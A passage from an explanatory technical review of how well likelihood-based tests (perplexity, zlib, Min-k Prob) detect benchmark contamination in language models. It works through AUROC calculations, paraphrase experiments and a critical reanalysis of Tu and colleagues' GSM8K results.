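Contamination was harder to detect on the other two benchmarks Sela tried. With one copy and rank-256 LoRA, perplexity classified 64 percent of problems correctly on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 59 percent on HumanEval, a set of Python tasks. With five copies, the figures were 95 and 97 percent.

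Sela's main target was CDD, a method that detects contamination by checking whether a model gives nearly the same answer each time it is sampled. On GSM8K with rank-256 LoRA, CDD's accuracy was 50, 59 and 92 percent for one, five and ten copies, against 75, 100 and 100 percent for perplexity. A model can evidently become better at predicting a text well before it starts to repeat it. Likelihood tests detect this earlier change, so they do not need full memorisation.

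### Repetition, model size, training stage or type of data?

Sela's experiment is the clearest evidence that repetition matters, because only the number of copies changes along each row of the table. But repetition isn't sufficient, since the general web pages in OLMo-Detect occur nine times on average and are still hard to detect. Shi, Xiang and colleagues conclude that repetition does not explain the differences between kinds of data, citing CoT-MATH, a set of maths problems from post-training. The effective methods detect these problems with an average AUROC of 74 percent despite only 1.5 copies per item.

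A similar set, CoT-GSM8K, does not show that items are easy to detect after few exposures. It reaches 90 percent with a listed average of 1.25 copies, but 1.25 matches the number of passes in post-training alone. Olmo 2 had already trained on the problems in mid-training, because they come from the GSM8K training set. Much of the signal probably comes from that earlier stage, since post-training used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and does not train the model to predict the question.

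Averaged over the effective methods that need no labels, the AUROC rises with model size, from 61 percent for the 1B model to 68 for the 13B, then gains only one more point at 32B. Duan, Suri and colleagues found a similar rise among Pythia models and attributed it to greater overfitting. In Olmo 2, however, the larger models were also trained on mid-training data more times. The table below shows how many copies of GSM8K and Stack Exchange the published recipe implies, along with the AUROC of perplexity.

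| Model | Copies | GSM8K | Stack Exchange | Program code (1 copy throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 | 73% | 55% | 58% |
| 7B | 3 | 85% | 58% | 60% |
| 13B | 10 | 98% | 60% | 60% |
| 32B | 10 | 98% | 63% | 60% |

Model size by itself seems to matter less than the overall trend suggests. For program code, where the number of copies stays the same, a model 32 times as large gives almost the same result. On GSM8K, the large gains come with the extra copies and stop when the copies stop increasing, although an AUROC of 98 percent leaves little room for improvement. Size may still have some effect, since Stack Exchange gains three points between 13B and 32B with no extra copies.

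For every size above 1B, the copies counted in the table were also spread across several training runs, because Olmo 2's developers repeated mid-training and averaged the resulting weights. Each of the three runs behind the 7B model included each item once, and no run behind the larger models included an item more than four times.

**Training stage.** Texts from mid-training are easier to detect than those from pretraining or post-training, but most of this difference comes from which datasets each stage contains. Stack Exchange and GSM8K both entered in mid-training with the same number of copies, yet perplexity's average AUROC is 59 percent for Stack Exchange and 89 percent for GSM8K. Excluding GSM8K and the two maths sets from post-training shrinks the gap between the best and worst stages from 17 points to 6 for the effective methods.

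Detection can still depend on which tokens the model learns to predict at a given training stage. In BioMistral-NLU's fine-tuning data, each example opened with a prompt that the model did not learn to predict. When Fu and colleagues computed perplexity on only the first 50 tokens of the RE-2012temp texts, the AUROC was 62.5 percent, compared with 99.4 percent for the first 200. A tester who scores only the question could miss a leak in which the model learned to predict only the answer.

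Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, is an even clearer case. It does not aim to make both responses more probable, and perplexity has an AUROC of only 42 percent on Olmo 2's preference data.

**The type of data** best explains the differences within OLMo-Detect. The eight effective methods average 86 percent on the three sets of purpose-built maths problems and 59 percent on everything else, and each method does better on the maths problems. Mathematical content does not explain the gap, because the same methods average only 57 percent on web pages about maths and 61 percent on the maths section of Stack Exchange.

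It is less clear why purpose-built problems are so detectable. Length does not explain it, since a longer text should normally give a test more evidence, and a GSM8K problem with its solution averages about 210 tokens, compared with about 1,450 for a web page in the benchmark. A plausible reason is that GSM8K problems are all written in much the same way. If unseen problems vary little in how predictable they are, even a modest gain in predictability from training will make the seen ones stand out. Ordinary variation among web pages could hide the same gain, as it did for the arXiv papers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the model also had some further exposure to GSM8K problems in post-training, which the count of six copies leaves out.

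### Seen and unseen problems from the same benchmark

The GSM8K result matters for in-distribution contamination because the seen and unseen problems come from the same benchmark and have the same format. The blind baseline, which uses only the wording of the problems, reached 52 percent, while zlib reached 99 percent on the two largest models. The tests must therefore be detecting something the model learned from the particular problems it saw.

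These figures show that likelihood tests can tell seen items from unseen ones even when both come from the same distribution, so a shared distribution alone can't explain why the tests fail on in-distribution contamination. Olmo 2 trained on thousands of GSM8K problems, which presumably made the held-out problems easier to predict too, but the problems it had seen were still easier to predict.

The tests rank the held-out problems below the seen ones, which is correct if the goal is to identify the problems the model saw. But an auditor checking whether Olmo 2 had trained on GSM8K-style material would need the tests to flag the held-out problems too, and an AUROC of 99 percent doesn't show whether they do.

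## Why does training on paraphrased or similar items leave the tests little to find?

The tests could pick out the GSM8K sentences in Olmo 2's training data because the model had learned those particular sentences. A model trained on paraphrases learns less about the original items, and a model trained only on other problems of the same kind learns nothing specific to them.

### Shared gain and item-specific gain

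A short calculation illustrates how this affects the AUROC. It assumes that every item gains the same amount, which is not true of real training.

Imagine training the same language model three times and measuring the mean log-probability per token of one benchmark item, x, after each run.

- The first run uses no data resembling the benchmark. The result, b, is the item's intrinsic predictability.
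- The second run adds many items of the same kind as x, but not x itself. The rise from the first run is the shared gain, g.
- The third run puts x in the place of one of the added items. The further rise is the item-specific gain, s.

An item in the training data then scores b + g + s, and an unseen item of the same kind scores b + g. Suppose that intrinsic predictability follows a bell curve across items, with standard deviation σ, and that seen and unseen items are otherwise alike.

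Now pick one seen and one unseen item at random and subtract their scores:

(b₁ + g + s) − (b₂ + g) = (b₁ − b₂) + s

The shared gain cancels. What remains has an average of s and a standard deviation of σ√2, because two items' predictabilities vary independently. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ( s / (σ√2) ) = Φ( d / √2 ), where d = s / σ

With a spread σ of 0.4, an item-specific gain of 0.02 gives an AUROC of 51 percent, and an item-specific gain of 0.5 gives 81 percent. With no item-specific gain, the AUROC is 50 percent, however large the shared gain is.

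The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate d roughly from a published AUROC. Perplexity's AUROC of 98 percent on GSM8K for the larger Olmo 2 models corresponds to a d of about 2.9, so the item-specific gain was nearly three times the ordinary variation between problems. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted randomly chosen MMLU questions into the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Perplexity had an AUROC of 53 percent for questions inserted once (a d of about 0.1), 63 percent for those inserted four times (about 0.5) and 86 percent for those inserted sixteen times (about 1.5). The gain from a single copy was therefore only about a tenth of the variation between questions.

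If a benchmark's items were never in the training data but many similar ones were, every item scores b + g, its intrinsic predictability plus a shared gain. Someone who sees only this model can't separate the two. An average log-probability of −0.7 could come from an easy benchmark with no contamination, or from a harder one where b averages −1.2 and g is 0.5.

A large shared gain can also limit the item-specific gain, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. If training on similar items has already raised an item's log-probability from −0.6 to −0.2, training on the item itself can add at most 0.2.

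### Shared gains in benchmark scores

Benchmark accuracy gives some idea of how large shared gains can be. Spiesberger and colleagues split several benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of the items in one half, together with worked solutions from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. The table gives the rise in accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half |
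|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | Exact copies or semantic duplicates | About 20 | About 20 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | Exact copies | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 2 | 7 |

The rise on the unseen half is a shared gain, and any extra rise on the seen half is item-specific. On MuSR, the whole gain was shared. On MBPP, exact copies produced both kinds of gain, while semantic duplicates raised scores less on the seen half than on the unseen half. An item-specific gain would favor the seen half, so it can't explain that difference, and chance probably accounts for some of it.

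The gains generally did not extend to related benchmarks, although one of these controls was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it. Fine-tuning on the texts most similar to MuSR items, excluding duplicates, barely changed accuracy.

A model can become more accurate at answering questions without assigning a higher likelihood to their wording. The MuSR result shows why a membership test may be the wrong tool, since a score can rise by 20 points without any difference between seen and unseen items. Spiesberger and colleagues expect memorisation tests to miss semantic duplicates, and recommend searching the training data instead where developers have published it.

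Training on some test questions does not always raise accuracy on the others. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models, a standard one and a "perturbed" one whose data also contained the inserted texts. On test questions that had not been inserted, the perturbed models were mostly no more accurate than the standard ones. Accuracy rose slightly on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and in some settings on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. It fell on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a sentence refers to.

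Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test examples in pretraining is too few to teach the task. All the texts they inserted, including books and biographies, made up only 0.08 percent of the 100 billion tokens in their smaller training set. Spiesberger and colleagues instead fine-tuned on half a benchmark at once. When they diluted synthetic duplicates of MuSR items to about 4 items in 10,000, their estimate of the rate in real training data, accuracy on held-out items still rose by 10 to 11 points. This experiment used fine-tuning with worked solutions, which may explain why its result differs from that of Wei and colleagues.

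### The gap between training loss and test loss

The formula for AUROC agrees with the theorem by Yeom and colleagues, in which the loss test's advantage is the generalisation error divided by the largest possible loss, B. In the illustration, the average loss is −(b̄ + g) on unseen items and −(b̄ + g + s) on seen ones, where b̄ is the average intrinsic predictability and g is the shared gain. Subtracting one from the other cancels g and leaves s, so the advantage would be s/B. This is only an analogy for a language model, but the shared gain cancels for the same reason.

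We should expect the tests to find little when a model improves equally on old and new examples, because that is ordinary generalisation. The model has learned something, but its losses don't show which examples it learned from.

Yeom and colleagues also used a known mathematical result that matches the third training run above. When a model is retrained with one training example replaced by another from the same distribution, its loss on the original example rises, on average, by the generalisation error. The average item-specific gain therefore equals the gap between training and test loss.

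Another of their theorems covers models that predict a number and whose errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. An attacker who knows how widely the errors spread on training examples and on new ones can guess membership from the size of an error. The attacker's advantage depends only on the ratio of the two spreads. If errors on new examples spread twice as widely as errors on training examples, the advantage is about 32 percentage points. If the spreads are equal, the advantage is zero, even if the model has cut its typical error from 10 to 1 on both groups.

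Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^ε. Yeom and colleagues proved that this limits the advantage of any membership test to e^ε − 1, which is about 10.5 percentage points when ε = 0.1. The guarantee restricts what a model can learn from any single example, but the model can still learn what thousands of examples have in common. In principle, a model could improve greatly on a benchmark by training on similar items while every possible membership test stayed close to chance.

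### Correcting for difficulty does not recover a shared gain

Zlib, the lowercase ratio and Min-k Prob are all meant to reduce the influence of difficulty on the score. In the illustration, a successful correction makes σ smaller, which raises the AUROC if there is an item-specific gain. The table shows the effect of a correction that halves σ.

| Item-specific gain | AUROC with spread 0.4 | AUROC with spread 0.2 |
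|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 51% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 96% |

The first row stays at 50 percent for any formula. If training gave the seen items no advantage and the two groups are otherwise alike, their token probabilities have the same distribution. A score computed from the text and those probabilities can then rank one group above the other only by chance.

Dividing log-perplexity by zlib-compressed length narrows the spread in scores if harder items also compress less well. Training on similar items lowers the log-perplexity of both seen and unseen items but leaves their compressed lengths unchanged, so zlib scores fall for both.

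Compressed length can also be a poor guide to difficulty, in which case dividing by it adds noise. This probably happened with the MMLU questions in Hubble, where zlib had an AUROC of 78 percent with sixteen copies, compared with 86 for perplexity. But in OLMo-Detect, zlib did slightly better than perplexity on average.

The lowercase ratio can remove a shared gain altogether. Suppose a clean model gives an item a log-perplexity of 1.2 and its lowercased copy 1.5. The ratio of the perplexities is exp(1.2 − 1.5), or about 0.74. If training on similar items lowers both log-perplexities by 0.5, they become 0.7 and 1.0, and the ratio is still 0.74. The lowercase ratio could therefore miss the shared gain even if the tester had a clean model to compare against. Some of the gain would remain if training helped more with the original than with the lowercased copy. The variant that uses only the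 lowercased text avoids this problem.

Min-k Prob leaves out the easiest tokens, so stock phrases alone no longer make an item look familiar. But the hardest tokens, which it keeps, may also be the ones that training on similar items helps least. Other word problems can teach a model that the last sentence often begins with "How many", but not that the baker in this problem sells 29 rolls. If "29" is among the hardest tokens and "How many" is not, the Min-k score reflects less of the gain from training on similar items than perplexity does.

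### Comparing two models

In a between-model comparison, an item scores b under the clean model and b + g + s under the contaminated one, so g no longer cancels. If δ stands for the effect of every difference between the models other than contamination, the AUROC becomes

AUROC = Φ( (g + s + δ) / (σ√2) )

Suppose the spread is 0.4, the shared gain is 0.3 and there is no item-specific gain. If the models are otherwise identical, the AUROC is 70 percent. If the contaminated model is also worse at predicting text in general, the AUROC is 50 percent with a δ of −0.3 and 30 percent with a δ of −0.6. A clean model that is larger or better trained than the comparison model could have a δ of 0.3, which would also give an AUROC of 70 percent and make it look contaminated.

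Many things can contribute to δ, such as a model's size, the mix of its training data, and later training to follow instructions. Some of them are hard to separate from contamination even in principle. For example, a model that trained on more school maths textbooks will probably predict GSM8K problems better. Whether that is a shared gain or a general improvement depends on how similar a textbook problem must be to a GSM8K problem to count as the same kind of item.

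Wei and colleagues trained their standard and perturbed models in the same way and on nearly the same text, so pairs like these avoid most of this problem.

The AUROC is also a poor way to test such a pair of models. It compares each item under one model with every item under the other, so differences in difficulty between items still add noise. If contamination raised every item's log-probability by exactly 0.02, and the spread across items was 0.4, the AUROC would be only 51 percent. A tester who compared each item's log-probability under the two models would see that all of them had risen.

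Whether a second model reveals a shared gain depends on what the experimenter compares. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) scored each passage by dividing its loss under a fine-tuned model by its loss under LLaMA-2 7B, then compared passages the fine-tuned model had seen with passages it had not. A shared gain would have lowered the ratio for both groups, so this comparison would not have revealed it. The second model only corrected for difficulty, much as compressed length does in the zlib test.

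### A paraphrase, token by token

A paraphrase falls between an exact copy and another problem of the same kind. Whether training on it produces a gain specific to the original item depends on which of that item's tokens become easier to predict.

The item about the baker reads, "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 29 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The training data might instead contain this paraphrase: "At a bakery, 6 trays hold 8 rolls each. Once 29 rolls are sold, what number remains?" Both versions share the numbers and the phrase "8 rolls each", so training on the paraphrase may raise the probability the model assigns to those tokens in the original. There is no particular reason for it to raise the probability of "fills" or "How many rolls are left".

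Some tokens in the original item can even become less likely. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so if training raises the probability of "hold" after the trays and "what number" at the start of the question, other words must lose probability there. The same shift can occur in the original item if the model processes the two contexts similarly.

Suppose the original has 20 tokens, and training on an exact copy would raise each token's log-probability by 0.5, for an item-specific gain of 0.5 per token. Training on the paraphrase instead raises the log-probability of five tokens by 0.5, lowers that of two by 0.25 and leaves the rest unchanged. The total gain is 2.0, or 0.1 per token. With a spread of 0.4, the AUROC falls from 81 percent for the exact copy to 57 percent for the paraphrase.

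A looser paraphrase leaves the tests even less to find. The earlier version of this problem, "Six trays in a bakery hold eight bread rolls apiece", also changed the numerals into words. A language model processes "6" and "six" as different tokens, so training on one can help it predict the other only if it has connected the two.

A model trained on paraphrases of a text may learn its facts without assigning the original wording a much higher likelihood. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of invented biographies and found that the models could supply many personal details, such as a person's university. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases did better than the one trained on equally many exact copies. But training on paraphrased MMLU questions did not enable the model to answer the originals, so a model may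 also learn neither the content nor the original wording.

Training on a close variant of a test item can also make a model do worse on that item. WinoGrande contains pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing one word reverses the answer. In "The lamp did not fit in the box because the _ was too big", the missing word is "lamp", but if "big" is changed to "small", it is "box". After training on one sentence of such a pair, Wei and colleagues' models did worse on the other sentence than on entirely new ones.

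### Near-duplicates and overlapping words

*Mosaic Memory* measured how much changed wording weakens the trace. Shilov and colleagues generated 100 passages of about 100 tokens each, placed ten versions of each passage in a book, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They chose only passages of similar perplexity, which keeps the spread σ small.

Training on ten exact copies of a text gave an AUROC of 90 percent, and training on a single exact copy gave 59 percent. When nine of the ten copies had 4 tokens replaced, the AUROC was 87 percent, and with 32 tokens replaced it was 68 percent. The altered copies evidently helped the model predict the original, even when about a third of their tokens were different.

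In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, a later and larger version of the work, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured such effects in units of exact copies. They recorded how the AUROC rose with the number of exact copies in the training data. They then calculated how many exact copies would give the same AUROC as a set of altered versions, and divided to get a value per altered version. A value of 1 means an altered version contributes as much as an exact copy, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

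For the models the researchers tested, the value was between 0.60 and 0.65 with 10 of 100 tokens replaced, and between 0.13 and 0.19 with half replaced. In one of the models, GPT-Neo, the value also dropped to about 0.53 when they rearranged blocks of tokens so that 10 percent of all token pairs were in the wrong order.

They also had three language models paraphrase the passages. The table shows how many exact copies one paraphrase is worth, again for GPT-Neo, and how much of the original wording the paraphrases kept on average.

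| Paraphrasing model | Value in exact copies | Single tokens shared | Runs of four tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 37 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 56 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 29 |

The more wording a paraphrase kept, the more it contributed. Three paraphrasing models are few, and a paraphrase that keeps more words may also stay closer to the original meaning. But wording is the better explanation, because when the researchers replaced 15 tokens with random ones, which garbles the meaning, the value was 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases. When they replaced 10 tokens, choosing plausible replacements instead of random ones raised the value only from 0.54 to 0.65. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mostly on the words themselves and much less on their meaning.

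These figures may not apply to benchmarks, for two reasons. The training data always included one exact copy of each passage, so the experiments show how much paraphrases add to an exact copy, not the effect of paraphrases alone. The models were also fairly small, and Shilov and colleagues note that larger ones trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

Cao and colleagues offer a rough comparison using program code from ordinary training data. They automatically rewrote Python functions, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition, changing the type of loop or renaming variables. Perplexity, zlib and Min-k Prob could hardly distinguish the original functions from the rewritten ones. If the models had strongly memorised the originals, the tests should have scored the rewritten versions as less familiar. However, they treated a function as contaminated if it predated a model's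 training cutoff, which does not prove that the model saw it.

### An experiment with paraphrased benchmark items

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, tested paraphrases on actual benchmark items. They continued the training of Pythia-160M for 400 steps on general text mixed with items from SQuAD, a set of questions with short answers. In the main condition they added 200 items and held out another 200. Each added item appeared four times, in one of four forms:

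- the exact question and answer
- a paraphrased question with the same answer
- the item with its words in shuffled order
- the answer without the question.

They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. For each seed, they also trained a clean model on the same background text, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but without the SQuAD items.

Their measure compares two gaps. The first is the difference in average log-probability between the added and the held-out items under the contaminated model. The second is the same difference under the clean model. Subtracting the second from the first removes any difference in difficulty between the two groups. In the notation of the illustration, with b̄₁ and b̄₂ as the average predictability of the added and the held-out items, the result is

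[(b̄₁ + g + s) − (b̄₂ + g)] − [b̄₁ − b̄₂] = s

Shihab and colleagues give the contrast in units based on the clean model's scores, so it plays the same role as d. The last column of the table converts it to an AUROC with the formula above. These AUROCs are illustrative and assume bell curves; the researchers did not measure them.

| Form of the added items | Contrast (mean ± standard deviation over seeds) | Implied AUROC |
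|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 1.01 ± 0.07 | 76% |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 69% |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 62% |
| Answer only | −0.01 ± 0.07 | 50% |

A paraphrase can therefore weaken the trace without erasing it. The contrast for paraphrases was clearly above zero for every seed. The shuffled items also left a trace despite losing their sentence structure, which fits the finding that shared words matter.

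The answer-only result shows why the clean models were necessary. The added items seemed to stand out by 0.19 under the contaminated model, but the gap was about the same under the clean model, so training on the answers had left no detectable trace. The repeated answers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result for paraphrases, although a model could still learn to connect an answer with a reworded question.

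The experiment is weaker evidence about how the four forms compare. The doses were not matched, because Shihab and colleagues found acceptable paraphrases for only 138 of the 200 items. The amount of text also differed between the forms. The forms ranked in the same order for all five seeds, but the differences between neighbouring forms were not statistically significant after correction for three comparisons. In two of the five paraphrase runs, a check on clean items also gave more false alarms than the researchers' preset limit.

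The paraphrases were fairly close to the originals. They had to keep the answer word for word, and two other language models had to agree that the old and new questions meant the same. The two questions could share up to 60 percent of all the different words they contained between them, so two ten-word questions could have seven words in common. This closeness may partly explain why the contrast for paraphrases was about 70 percent of that for exact copies, while a paraphrase in Shilov and colleagues' experiments was worth only 13 to 34 percent of an exact copy. These figures also measure different things, so they could differ even if the paraphrases were equally close.

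Comparing trained items with held-out items cancels out any gain they share. If training on 200 SQuAD questions made all SQuAD questions easier to predict, the held-out questions would gain too, and the comparison would not show the effect. Shihab and colleagues' theory of how large an audit must be also assumes that contamination does not change the scores of unseen items, which they list as a limitation. Measuring a shared gain requires comparing a contaminated model's scores with a clean model's on items that neither was trained on.

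## What do experiments show when a model is trained on similar items?

Tu and colleagues compared models this way using their two halves of the GSM8K test set, GSM-i and GSM-ii. They scored the same items under a clean model and under contaminated ones. None of the models had trained on GSM-ii. Their experiment provides the main direct evidence of how the four likelihood tests respond to in-distribution contamination.

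### Accuracy on the seen and unseen halves

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, LLaMA2-7B and the smaller Phi-2, on sets of 25,000 examples. They trained the clean models only on OpenOrca. For the others, they replaced some OpenOrca examples with one or five copies of each item from GSM-i or from GPT-4's paraphrases of GSM-i. They describe these as 2 and 10 percent contamination, but 657 items are 2.6 percent of 25,000 examples, and five copies of each are 13.1 percent.

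The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B in percent. The last column is an average over five other maths benchmarks.

| Added to OpenOrca | GSM-i | GSM-ii | Other maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 | 5.6 | 27.2 |
| GSM-i, one copy | 26.9 | 18.1 | 32.6 |
| GSM-i, five copies | 94.1 | 15.7 | 26.1 |
| Paraphrases, one copy | 16.4 | 14.3 | 28.0 |
| Paraphrases, five copies | 29.7 | 30.4 | 24.7 |

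Training on five copies of GSM-i raised accuracy to 94.1 percent on those items but only to 15.7 percent on GSM-ii, so most of that gain was item-specific. Training on five copies of the paraphrases raised accuracy by about 25 points on both halves, so the model gained no more on problems it had seen reworded than on problems it had never seen. Phi-2 showed much the same pattern, with 27.4 percent on GSM-i and 31.5 percent on GSM-ii.

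Five copies of the paraphrases raised accuracy on GSM-ii by about 25 points, while five exact copies raised it by only about 10. With a single copy, the exact version had helped slightly more than the paraphrase. It is unclear why this reversed, since both sets held the same number of problems, repeated equally often.

Tu and colleagues conclude that contamination raises scores on similar tests without improving general mathematical reasoning. The five-copy results fit this conclusion. With paraphrases, the average on the other maths benchmarks fell from 27.2 to 24.7 percent. But a single copy raised that average, by about 6 points for Phi-2 with either kind of data. A little GSM8K material evidently helped with other maths problems, and repeating it removed the benefit.

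It is also debatable whether those benchmarks have a different distribution. Three of the five (SVAMP, MAWPS and ASDiv) are themselves collections of maths word problems, and the embedding plot that Tu and colleagues use to justify the division covers only the other two.

The clean model's 5.6 percent is a low starting point. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports 14.6 percent on GSM8K for the same LLaMA2-7B without fine-tuning, using a prompt with five worked examples. Tu and colleagues count only exact matches, so part of the rise to 30.4 percent may come from learning the expected answer format. Even so, 30.4 percent is about twice the 14.6 percent the model scored without fine-tuning.

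### The AUROCs

For the likelihood tests, Tu and colleagues used only LLaMA2-7B and took the negatives from the OpenOrca model. An AUROC above 50 percent means that items tend to score as more familiar under the contaminated model than under the OpenOrca model. GSM-hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. The table marks cases of exact contamination, where the model was trained on the same texts that the test scored.

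| Model trained on | Test | GSM-i | GSM-ii | Paraphrases | GSM-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-i | Zlib | 50.1 (exact) | 31.3 | 23.4 | 37.6 |
| GSM-i | Perplexity | 57.7 (exact) | 40.1 | 21.8 | 31.1 |
| GSM-i | Lowercase | 61.7 (exact) | 37.2 | 15.6 | 33.2 |
| GSM-i | Min-k Prob | 91.7 (exact) | 56.8 | 14.7 | 79.8 |
| Paraphrases | Zlib | 23.7 | 16.9 | 66.5 (exact) | 26.3 |
| Paraphrases | Perplexity | 20.2 | 23.3 | 62.9 (exact) | 27.2 |
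| Paraphrases | Lowercase | 23.2 | 21.9 | 63.7 (exact) | 13.2 |
| Paraphrases | Min-k Prob | 34.3 | 13.6 | 93.8 (exact) | 15.1 |

Tu and colleagues conclude from these figures that the four tests work for exact contamination but fail for in-distribution contamination, where they say the AUROCs are below 50 percent. Their own detector, which uses the model's internal states, scored above 99 percent throughout. The table supports a more complicated conclusion about the four tests.

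Zlib and perplexity barely work even for exact contamination of GSM-i. Zlib scores 50.1 percent, which is chance level, and perplexity does little better at 57.7. This is surprising for fine-tuning on a small dataset, because in Sela's experiments with full fine-tuning, perplexity perfectly separated seen from unseen GSM8K problems after three passes over a single copy. Something in the design of this comparison must be obscuring a signal that the tests can normally detect.

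The likeliest culprit is a general difference between the two models, the quantity δ in the previous section's formula. Comparing GSM-i with GSM-ii under the same contaminated model removes it. If the two halves are equally hard and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the between-model AUROCs imply these within-model ones:

| Test | GSM-i against clean model | GSM-ii against clean model | Implied AUROC, GSM-i against GSM-ii |
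|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 50% | 31% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 40% | 67% |
| Lowercase | 62% | 37% | 73% |
| Min-k Prob | 92% | 57% | 89% |

The last column comes from converting each of the first two figures to its position on a standard bell curve, subtracting the second position from the first, and converting the difference back to a percentage. For perplexity, the positions are 0.19 and −0.25, the difference is 0.44, and 67 percent of the curve lies below that. Tu and colleagues did not measure these within-model AUROCs, so the figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that all four tests, including zlib, contained information about which half the model had seen.

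Most of the in-distribution results are far from chance. Of the 24 figures in the table for texts the model had not trained on, 21 are below 40 percent and two are between 40 and 60. If Tu and colleagues scored all 657 items under each model, an AUROC near 50 would have a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of items alone, so sampling noise can't explain values like 14.7. The scores distinguished the two models, but in the wrong direction, because training on similar material made the items look less familiar.

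For example, the model trained on five copies of the paraphrases answered over five times as many GSM-ii questions correctly as the clean model did. Yet perplexity's AUROC on GSM-ii was 23.3 percent after training on paraphrases, so a GSM-ii item under the contaminated model looked more familiar than one under the clean model in fewer than a quarter of pairs. (Tu and colleagues do not state whether the AUROCs come from the models with one copy or five, but accuracy on GSM-ii rose in both cases.)

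The other exceptions to their summary are the two in-distribution figures above 50, both from Min-k Prob. The 79.8 percent on GSM-hard may reflect detection of near-copies of training texts rather than of merely similar items. GSM-hard keeps the wording of GSM8K problems and changes the numbers, so many of its items are near-copies if it includes reworked versions of the GSM-i problems, which the model trained on.

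All 32 figures also depend on the same clean model. If that model happened to be good at predicting GSM8K problems, every AUROC in the table would be too low, so the low values are not independent evidence that the tests fail. Tu and colleagues give no error bars, citing the cost of running so many models. The table therefore doesn't show how much the figures would change if they repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed.

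### Why might the scores have reversed?

Overfitting is one possible cause. A model trained repeatedly on a few hundred texts can become too confident in their exact wording. Suppose that after "A baker", a clean model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "fills" and 0.2 to "loads". After several training passes over the version with "fills", it might assign 0.98 to "fills" and 0.005 to "loads", which would lower the log-probability of "loads" from −1.6 to −5.3.

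In a 60-token paraphrase, this one-token change lowers the mean log-probability by about 0.06. The Min-20% score averages only the twelve least likely tokens, so it falls by about 0.3 if "loads" was already among them. This would fit the results for the model trained on GSM-i, where Min-k Prob had the lowest AUROC of the four tests on the paraphrases.

Training on five copies lowered accuracy on the other maths benchmarks, while training on one copy did not, which is also consistent with overfitting. But clashes between particular words can't be the whole explanation, because they should lower AUROCs most when the model was trained on a different version of the same problem. For the model trained on paraphrases, three of the four tests had lower AUROCs on GSM-ii, whose problems it had not been trained on, than on GSM-i, whose problems it had been trained on in paraphrased form.

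The AUROCs may depend more on writing style than on individual problems. People wrote the GSM8K problems, and GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases. The model trained on GSM-i had lower AUROCs on the paraphrases than on GSM-ii for every test, and the model trained on paraphrases had low AUROCs on all three sets that keep GSM8K's wording. Each model may have learned to assign higher probability to text in the style of its training data. That would not explain why three tests had AUROCs below 50 percent on GSM-ii for the model trained on GSM-i, since those two sets share a style.

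No direct evidence supports any of these explanations. Experimenters could test them by scoring each model on ordinary text unrelated to maths and repeating all the scores at several points during fine-tuning. A decline on every kind of text would indicate that the contaminated model had become a worse predictor in general, while a decline only with repeated copies would favour overfitting.

### What exactly did the tests score?

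Another explanation is that the tests did not measure the likelihood of the benchmark items in the usual way. Tu and colleagues checked how settings affect the results and report that the performance of the other methods "significantly deteriorates when the temperature exceeds 0.3". Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token when it generates text. At low temperatures it nearly always picks the most probable token, and at higher ones it picks less probable tokens more often.

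Scoring a fixed text involves no such choice, so temperature should have no effect on perplexity, zlib, the lowercase test or Min-k Prob.

Temperature could affect the results if the code adjusted the probabilities for it before computing the scores. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5. This wider gap between likely and unlikely tokens can change how two texts rank. Temperature could also matter if the tests scored text that the model had generated in response to an item. The scores would then measure the model's confidence in its own answer, and the AUROCs would be of little use for judging whether the item was familiar.

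The published instructions for Tu and colleagues' code cover how to fine-tune the contaminated models and train the new detector, but not how to compute the four baseline scores. Before relying on the AUROCs, readers would need to check the code itself to see which tokens were used to compute those scores and whether temperature affected the tokens' probabilities.

Tu and colleagues also set the temperature to 1 throughout their experiments, well above the 0.3 at which they found that the baselines began to deteriorate. Their main table may therefore understate how well the four tests would do with the same models and code at a lower temperature.

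The accuracy results do not depend on any of this. They show that training on similar items can greatly improve a model's accuracy, and that the improvement is the same whether or not the training data included reworded versions of the test problems. The AUROCs are much weaker evidence about what likelihood tests can detect.

### Training on rephrased test questions

Yang and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a model could reach a very high score by training on reworded test questions, even when those questions passed the usual checks for shared wording.

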